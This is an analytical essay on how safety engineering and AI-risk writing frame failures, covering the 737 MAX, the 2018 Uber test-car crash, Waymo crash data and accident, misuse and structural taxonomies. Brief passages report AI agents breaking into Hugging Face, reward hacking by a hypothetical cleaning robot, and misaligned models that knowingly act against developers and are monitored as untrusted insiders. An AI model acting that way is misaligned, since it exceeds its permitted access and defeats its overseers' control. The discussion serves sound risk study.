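STPA turns each cause into a safety requirement. An analysis made after two crashes will probably arrive at the right requirements, so it cannot show that STPA would have prevented the crashes. Boeing's engineers had asked about the single sensor and the repeated commands before the crashes, but their questions did not lead to a redesign. MCAS was a control that Boeing had added to correct a handling problem, which gives some support to Perrow's warning that safeguards add complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson on this point and argue that an added control can help if engineers derive it from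 an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. They also warn that people may mistake a system that has passed an STPA analysis for a safe one.

### Adapting the method to AI

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI projects and used the experience to write a guideline for people without safety training, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). One project was a Dutch statistical model meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspect it. Another was a program that learns to set insulin doses and delivers them without human approval. The third concerned image generators that artists use to plan videos.

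PHASE keeps the same steps but adds losses such as those of privacy, a patient's autonomy and an artist's creativity. It also extends the control structure back into development. In the sepsis project, the people preparing the data might choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. A model trained on those variables could score well in tests but only confirm what doctors already suspect.

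Once the model is in use, hospital policy determines whether it controls doctors' work. Its warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but the same model controls part of their work if the hospital requires them to act on the warning. Across the projects, the researchers often found that feedback between teams was missing, for instance where developers trained a model on data that another group had collected earlier for its own reasons.

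The evidence for PHASE is limited. Its claimed benefits come from the researchers' reflections on their own three analyses. Four graduate students also tried a draft of the method. The researchers did not test whether PHASE finds more hazards than another method, and none of the projects involved AI agents. They also acknowledge that a vocabulary of control and feedback describes collaboration and informal influence poorly.

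An engineer could read the reset rule in MCAS and see that it allowed repeated commands, but developers often cannot read the rules a neural network learns. They choose its training data and design but do not write those rules. An analyst can still specify what a neural network's outputs may affect and who can interrupt them, so PHASE is likely to be more useful for setting limits around the network than for explaining its errors.

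### How a known danger becomes acceptable

Finding a hazard helps only if someone acts on it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people at NASA failed to act on a known hazard before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, but each flight that returned safely made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice the normalization of deviance. It can happen even when the people involved sincerely believe that they are being careful.

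Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from this literature and argue that all four operate in AI laboratories:

| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Claimed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule left cautious engineers having to prove danger | Commercial and national rivalry makes safety tests look like obstacles |
| False assurance from prior success | O-rings had survived earlier flights | Good benchmark scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
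| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour blocks information | At Three Mile Island, warnings did not reach people able to act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees certified Boeing's work for the FAA | Laboratories write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The claim about oversight is the easiest to check, because laboratories publish their oversight policies. For the claims about pressure and secrecy, the paper relies heavily on public statements by researchers who resigned, and people who leave in protest are not a representative sample. It also cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

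Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". They propose a test that they have not yet carried out. If laboratories are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety; if they are normalising deviance, the changes should follow moves by competitors. They also admit that engineers can inspect an O-ring but often cannot tell whether an odd output from an AI system is a warning sign. AI laboratories are also more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, though they argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same.

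The MAX is an imperfect example of the theory. It had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash, so there was no long run of safe flights to make people comfortable with MCAS. Boeing's discussions of training costs look more like deliberate calculation, the explanation Vaughan rejected for Challenger. The FAA's role fits better, because its trust in Boeing had grown over decades of mostly successful collaboration.

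### Freak accidents and known hazards

Kroll and colleagues go beyond Vaughan's single case and argue that people usually knew of the hazards behind so-called freak accidents, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. In one of their examples, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

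This conflicts with Perrow's emphasis on interactions that nobody could have foreseen. The paper does not fully resolve the conflict, since it also cites Perrow's claim that unforeseen interactions cause disasters. Both views can be right about the same disaster if people knew of each hazard separately but had not imagined them together. That does not fit the MAX, because by Boeing's own account, its experts had considered a faulty sensor causing repeated activations. They foresaw the interaction but misjudged what pilots could do about it.

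The remedies differ too. If dangerous interactions are unforeseeable, the only protection is a simpler or looser system, but if people already know of them, the organisation can give warnings more force. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive. They point to large internet companies that set an "error budget", a limit on how much their services may fail. Once a service exceeds that limit, its engineers can delay new features, and managers can override them only by giving something up.

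The paper takes its examples from disasters, so Perrow's objection to reasoning backwards from accidents applies to it too. People on a large engineering project send many worried emails, and an organisation that stopped work for every one would never finish. The MAX warnings were stronger than most because Boeing also had a simulator result.

### What aviation learned from its crashes

Air travel is the best evidence for the accident framing. The risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen enormously since the early decades of jet travel, and even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges significant safety advances in the two decades before the MAX crashes. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasting helped, but much of the progress came from investigating crashes one at a time, finding what had gone wrong and correcting it across the fleet. This progress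 did not require giving up airliners, which Perrow placed in the same corner of his chart as nuclear plants.

The FAA's list of seven safety issues on the MAX includes repairs to both parts and structures. Two items deal with the miscalibrated sensor and the inactive alert, parts that did not work as intended. One adds pilot procedures and training. The other four change how components are connected and how much authority MCAS has. MCAS must now use both sensors, may act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and must leave the pilots enough control to recover. The two flight computers also check each other's stabiliser commands. The list does not cover the delegation of certification work to Boeing, which Congress addressed separately in a December 2020 law.

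Learning from single crashes also depends on institutions. Barkett and colleagues note that the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Pilots and others can report near misses anonymously and without blame through a separate system. Airlines can therefore learn from their competitors' failures. The method of correcting one fault after another fairly belongs to the accident framing, but it works because of an institutional structure that AI developers mostly lack.

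Even in aviation, the first correction after an accident can be too narrow. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. This was an interim measure, and the FAA had also told Boeing to work on the software. But MCAS kept the same control over the stabiliser, and four months later an Ethiopian Airlines crew died in much the same way. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how fast the pilots reacted.

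## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

Uber's self-driving test cars also relied on a person to react in time when the software failed to handle a situation. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe later used the crash to argue that some risks from AI are neither accidents nor misuse.

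### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the event from the car's recordings. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

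Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that class usually go. But the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed, and it assumed that anything classified as "other" was standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
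|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
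| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, start of a gradual slowdown |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not predict that she was about to step in front of the car.

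Uber had designed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm, which might otherwise have caused needless, violent braking, and gave the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

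Uber also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. From a steady speed, the car therefore needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, but it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation suggests that without the pause, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles per hour, compared with the actual 39.

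The Volvo had a factory-installed system that warned drivers and braked for pedestrians. Uber had this system switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a motorised dummy. The car therefore already had the kind of better part that someone using the accident framing would call for.

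The operator could also have prevented the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

### What the investigators found at Uber and in Arizona

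The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

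Automation complacency is the tendency to watch an automated system less carefully the more reliably it works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Better software would have given her even fewer reasons to look up, which could have weakened the safeguard meant to catch the software's remaining errors.

Uber had made this more likely about five months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. But the second person could also watch for hazards, and their presence would have discouraged the operator from watching television. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, though they found violations when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone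 policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It used motorised dummies to train operators for such crossings, and operators told investigators they routinely met these pedestrians. Yet the software did not include crossing there among a pedestrian's possible goals.

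Uber's crash record gave less warning. The company's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but the Uber car struck something in only two of them, a bent bollard and a parked car. Someone who looked only at past crashes could reasonably have thought the main danger was other drivers rear-ending the car.

The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. The people closest to the cars could stop an individual car, but according to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, operators and other staff could not halt the testing programme if they saw a danger.

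Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing. If a car had a person inside, the state imposed no safety requirements beyond those for ordinary traffic. Companies testing empty cars had to submit a statement that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking it. Macrae reports that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked the company's licences for flouting its rules. Federal regulators asked developers to submit safety reports voluntarily and did not assess them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended making the reports mandatory and having regulators evaluate them. It also criticised Arizona for leaving its testing requirements unchanged after Herzberg's death.

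Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. He defined "accident" narrowly, as Scott and Yampolskiy do. But much of what he considered predictable was human inattention, and he criticised the operator, Herzberg, Uber and the federal regulator in turn, so he did not place the cause mainly in the company.

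### The moral crumple zone

Only the operator was held criminally responsible. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB's finding on the probable cause of the crash did not determine criminal responsibility, because the agency does not assign legal blame.

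This resembles a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, and argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or by design.

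The outcome in Tempe matches the pattern, since the person in the driver's seat was convicted and the company was not charged. It is harder to decide whether the blame was misplaced. The operator had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and she knew the rule against using a phone. The captain of Lion Air flight 610, by contrast, was trying to counteract software that Boeing had left out of his manual. If limited control means being unable to prevent the harm, the operator does not fit Elish's description.

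The safety driver fits the structural framing better if control also depends on what people can realistically keep doing. Uber asked her to sit alone for hours, watching a machine that rarely needed her, and to respond within seconds when it did. The NTSB says research consistently finds that humans are "very poor at this task". The car's alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to act on. But she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and a show had been streaming for the whole trip, so she was not an attentive driver who lost concentration after a long shift.

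A more careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night. But Uber's infrequent checks had already caught 18 operators using phones, so the company could expect some to be distracted on any given evening. Prosecuting one operator might deter others, but it would still leave each car with a single, unsupervised operator. The conviction can therefore be fair to her without addressing most of what made the crash likely.

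The NTSB's investigation also shows that blame can extend beyond the person closest to an accident. Uber appeared throughout its findings. Before resuming tests, the company restored the second operator, set up a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It made these changes without facing a criminal case.

### Macrae's five domains of risk

Macrae, who studies risk in organisations at the University of Nottingham, used the crash to build a general framework for failures of autonomous systems. He collected 48 documents about this one crash, including official investigation reports, company papers and detailed news stories. He labelled every relevant factor in each document, then compared the labels and merged them into broader concepts. He repeated the process until the concepts accounted for all the patterns of failure he had found.

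The result has five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. Their initials, in the American spelling, give the framework its name, SOTEC. The crash contains facts that fit each name, although several would fit more than one:

| Domain | A fact from the crash |
|---|---|
| Structural | The car held back its brakes and depended on the operator, but gave her no alert |
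| Organisational | Uber had no dedicated safety manager |
| Technological | The software discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object |
| Epistemic | Uber had recordings of its operators but rarely looked at them |
| Cultural | Some drivers reportedly felt pressed to cover as many miles as possible |

The table labels only one domain "structural", but the structural framing covers most of the table. Even the technological entry, which seems closest to a component failure, describes software working as Uber had designed it. The car recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

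The framework helps investigators look beyond the software and the driver. It cannot show how much each domain contributed, because Macrae, like the investigators Perrow criticised, had no comparison with systems that ran safely. Macrae also designed his coding to be sensitive to existing theories of risk, including Perrow's and Vaughan's, so his finding of organisational and cultural causes supports those theories less than it would if he had started without them.

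### Whether better cars prevent the harm

Under the accident framing, better systems should prevent deaths like Herzberg's, and a simulation by Uber supports this. The company reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But a company can easily fix a crash when it already knows how it happened, so crash rates over many miles are a stronger test.

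Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the most useful record because its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its researchers count the cars' crashes regardless of fault and compare them with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their first large comparison, by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo's rate was 80 percent lower for crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent lower for crashes reported to the police. The researchers corrected for differences in vehicles and roads and for unreported crashes.

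A later peer-reviewed paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. On its website, Waymo now reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, based on more than 270 million miles up to June 2026.

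The last figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 serious crashes, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. A few more crashes would noticeably change the percentage but would not erase the difference. Deaths are even harder to compare, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile for human drivers too.

Waymo produced these comparisons itself, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's first study had found a smaller reduction. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.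 This could be chance, since Austin still accounts for less than a tenth of Waymo's miles, but it could also mean that a good record in one city does not carry over to another. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Researchers can use insurance claims to check whether safer equipment alone explains the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with two human benchmarks, drivers in general and drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the recent cars.

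Waymo's property claims were 12 percent of the general rate and 14 percent of the rate for recent cars, so the rate for recent cars was about 86 percent of the general one. Its injury claims were 8 percent and 10 percent of those rates, so for injuries the rate for recent cars was about 80 percent of the general one. Recent cars therefore had roughly 14 to 20 percent fewer claims than cars in general, and some of that may be due to who buys them. Automatic braking and similar aids help human drivers, but they account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

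That leaves the software's perception and judgement, and the way Waymo runs its service. The crash rates cannot separate them because they reflect the combined effect of the sensors, the maps, the choice of streets and the company's decisions about when a car is ready. A sharp fall in intersection crashes could come from seeing other cars sooner or from driving more cautiously. Waymo has also removed the arrangement that failed in Tempe. Its cars have no operator on board who could become complacent, so the company cannot count on a person in the car to brake when the software does not.

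The large fall in injuries is strong evidence that driverless cars need not harm people at the rate human drivers do. It supports the broad form of the accident framing, that better systems prevent harm, but does not show that better components would be enough without a better organisation. A study that compared companies on the same streets would come closer to separating the effects of components and organisation. Chen and Shladover (2024) did this in San Francisco with driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise, but those companies differed in both software and management. Uber's later tests could not have separated the effects either, because the company changed several things at once. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car had new software, two operators and a camera that chimed when the driver looked away, and drove at no more than 25 miles per hour around a one-mile loop.

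## Accident, misuse and structure as classes of catastrophic AI risk

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI mostly have to reason about events that have not happened, and they usually start by sorting them into classes. By 2019 the common classes were accident and misuse. Each class tends to have its own experts and remedies, so people who disagree about how to classify a risk are also disagreeing about who should act on it.

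### Accidents as errors of design

The standard definition of the accident class comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from the poor design of real AI systems. More loosely, an accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

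"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for speed may knock over a vase, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its vision, an example of reward hacking. Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, because answering a question about every stray object on the floor would take too much of people's time. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

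This definition allows for blame, because it covers designers who were careless about how the system learned, but it does not cover the manager who set the deadline. Amodei and colleagues support work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy but treat these as separate problems. They also note that people often call reducing accident risk "AI safety", a usage that excludes the company's incentives from the subject.

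*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real failures. One was the fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in 2016, when its Autopilot system failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, which is the kind of safety feature that researchers recommend, but he had come to rely on Autopilot and did nothing. Similarly, Uber could check on its operators but rarely did.

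Raji and Dobbe also point out that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where failures were to be expected. This is their best argument against the 2016 definition, which requires the result to be unexpected. A defender of the definition can answer that the companies expected failures in general but not those particular crashes. But the same is true of most hazards, and Boeing could have said it about its sensors.

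Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example raises a different problem, which is that a system can do what its designer wants and still harm people who had no say in the design. Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and a class action accused it of exposing subscribers' private records. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without the threat of legal liability.

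A few selected cases cannot show how often organisations are the main cause of failure. The paper also overstates one case by calling Uber's safety culture the official cause of the crash. The NTSB linked it only to contributing factors. The cases do show that a developer could work through all five research problems and still miss the reasons deployed systems fail. The research is still useful, since a Tesla that recognised the truck would not have needed its driver to prevent the crash.

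### The case for a structural class

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the accident and misuse framings both focus on the last step before a harm. Someone thinking about misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone thinking about accidents tries to make an engineer more patient, competent or careful. Both framings assume that changing one agent would greatly reduce the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are interested in situations where it would not. They compare these to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

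Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change the incentives of states and firms even if every system works as intended. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's ability to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped a state track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival might fear losing its weapons and escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the war itself. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. As a historical parallel, they cite the European railways of 1914. On one disputed account, the railways' interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

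In the other direction, existing incentives affect how people build and use AI. Their example is the Uber crash. In their account, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Governments can relieve such pressure on firms through regulation and liability, but no comparable authority can do so for governments, which makes the same problem harder to solve for autonomous weapons.

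The NTSB's full report, published later in 2019, supports only part of this story. Uber did hold back the brakes to avoid needless stops, but it disabled Volvo's own braking system for technical reasons. The one-agent test is also hard to apply to the crash without specifying whether an agent is a person, a company or a country. A different engineer would have faced the same pressure, which makes the risk look structural. But if the agent is Uber, a change in one agent could have mattered a great deal, since the company needed nobody else's help to make the safety changes it adopted after the crash.

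### From a perspective to a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective, but other writers soon used it as a category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists accident, misuse and structural risks that organisations need to manage.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warn against mixing the two uses. If structure is a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it. They also identify two narrower groups of risks that the perspective brings out: AI risks with structural causes, such as a developer neglecting safety to keep up with a competitor, and non-AI dangers that AI makes worse, such as nuclear instability. Both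 groups overlap with accident and misuse.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds a third group for feedback loops, such as when distrust over autonomous weapons leads to an arms build-up that deepens the distrust. He holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and concedes that it is hard to say which cause in a loop comes first. If nearly every risk is structural, though, planners learn very little from classifying a risk that way.

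Clarke came to doubt his own scheme, writing in a comment under the post that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could name each risk after whatever mostly causes it, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. His doubt is a good reason to stop sorting risks into three categories. It doesn't refute the one-agent test, which is about what would reduce a risk, not what causes it.

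A simple calculation shows why the test is worth keeping. Suppose five companies are each about to release a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If one company cancels its release, the figure falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If a common rule makes all five halve their own risk, it falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Each company adds only about seven percentage points to the total, so none can remove most of the danger alone. Even a seven-point reduction is lost if a rival fills the gap in the market with an equally risky system.

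### Which word excuses the people responsible?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made the moral case against the old classes, accident and misuse, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. In his view, calling the result an accident absolves the developers, who should have known better. He also thinks it is wrong to call it misuse, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He argues that people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

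Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied in the comments that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Someone who drives with their eyes closed on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident and is plainly at fault. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame in its report. Byrnes wants to keep the distinction because newcomers often assume that talk of AI killing everyone must refer to a villain who wants that outcome, and he needs a short way to say that the people who switched the system on didn't want it.

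The two men are drawing a line at different heights on the same scale. A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post supplied the scale, which comes from law. Applied to the health insurer that refuses valid claims, it looks like this:

| Legal term | What the person knew | The insurer's manager |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Wants the software to refuse valid claims |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Wants lower costs and knows that the rule will block valid claims |
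| Recklessness | Knew the harm might follow | Knows that the software may misread codes and uses it anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known | Never asks how often the software misreads codes |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Tests the software well, but an unforeseeable fault alters the codes |

Byrnes uses "accident" for roughly everything below intent, while Krueger reserves it for the bottom row. Krueger's objection succeeds against anyone who uses the word in his narrow sense and offers misuse as the only alternative, because that leaves out recklessness and negligence. Byrnes's defence also succeeds, because it matters whether anybody wanted the harm, and the remedies differ accordingly. Their positions were closer by the end of the exchange. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, and gave the example of a war in which both sides use advanced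 AI to win and humanity dies in the crossfire. Krueger had added to his post that he objected mainly to pairing the two words.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the opposite moral argument. He wrote that calling the failure of a company's deployed product an accident invites people to ask why the company didn't deal with the problem, as they asked Boeing about the 737 MAX. "Structural", by contrast, suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

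Some writing about AI organisations supports Shah's worry. Barkett and colleagues describe companies drifting towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics, which a chief executive could take to mean that they are not to blame. Kroll and colleagues give an equally structural account, but they name duties that an executive can be held accountable for neglecting, such as appointing senior staff responsible for safety, rewarding employees who raise awkward doubts and examining the company's own conduct after a near miss.

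A structural explanation therefore excuses people only if it stops before naming who could have changed the structure. The Boeing managers who approved the wider authority for MCAS worked within a structure, but they also made a decision. Harsher words would not settle the matter either. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" but does not feel reckless will conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else.

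Whether a risk is structural is a separate question from who is to blame for it. Blame depends on what a person knew and had the power to do, while the one-agent test depends on whether changing that person's behaviour would have been enough to prevent the harm. In the example of the five companies, each chief executive is reckless, and the risk is also structural.

Two years later, Shah was lead author and Dafoe a co-author of a Google DeepMind paper that blurs this difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented, which is the one-agent test. A diagram in the paper summarises the class as harms where "no single agent is at fault". That does not follow from the definition, since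 all five chief executives in the earlier example are at fault.

### How the classes affect plans for catastrophe

That paper uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches the most skilled one percent of adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and it sorts their causes into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It divides the old accident class into misalignment and mistakes according to what the AI "knows". A system is misaligned if it knowingly acts against its developer's intent, whereas a system that overloads a power line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake.

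"Knowing" here covers any cause of the harm that lies in the model or its training, whether or not the model can put it into words, so a loan model biased against a minority counts as misaligned. Much of what Amodei and colleagues called accidents, including reward hacking, therefore now falls under misalignment. This also changes the remedies, since engineers facing misalignment are advised not only to train the system better but also to treat it as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access.

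Shah and colleagues leave two of the four classes, mistakes and structural risks, out of their plan. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, though they acknowledge that this partly reflects their high threshold for what counts as severe. They exclude structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create. This division of labour is sensible if someone else works on the excluded risks. But a reader who takes the plan for a complete account of AI safety will overlook structural risks such as the race between companies.

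Other writers classify the risks differently. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named four sources of risk in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023): malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Their scheme puts competition and poor safety culture on the same level as the AI's behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has three main classes: misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It lists competition and accidents separately as "amplifiers" that make every class worse.

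| Source of the danger | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry leads companies to release systems too early | AI race | Amplifier: race dynamics | Structural risk, outside the plan |
| A developer is careless | Organisational risks | Amplifier: accident or indifference | No class of its own |
| A system pursues a goal its developer did not want | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Misalignment |
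| People gradually hand control to AI | Mostly under the AI race | Systemic risk | Structural risk, outside the plan |

A real programming error can be classified in three ways, depending on the scheme. While training a version of its GPT-2 language model, OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this an accident. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, it is misalignment, because the reward function was wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have reason to call it an organisational risk, because nobody was watching. The first label suggests checking the code, the second improving the oversight of models, and the third having someone awake during a training run. The first and last of these measures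 take little effort, and a laboratory could easily adopt all three.

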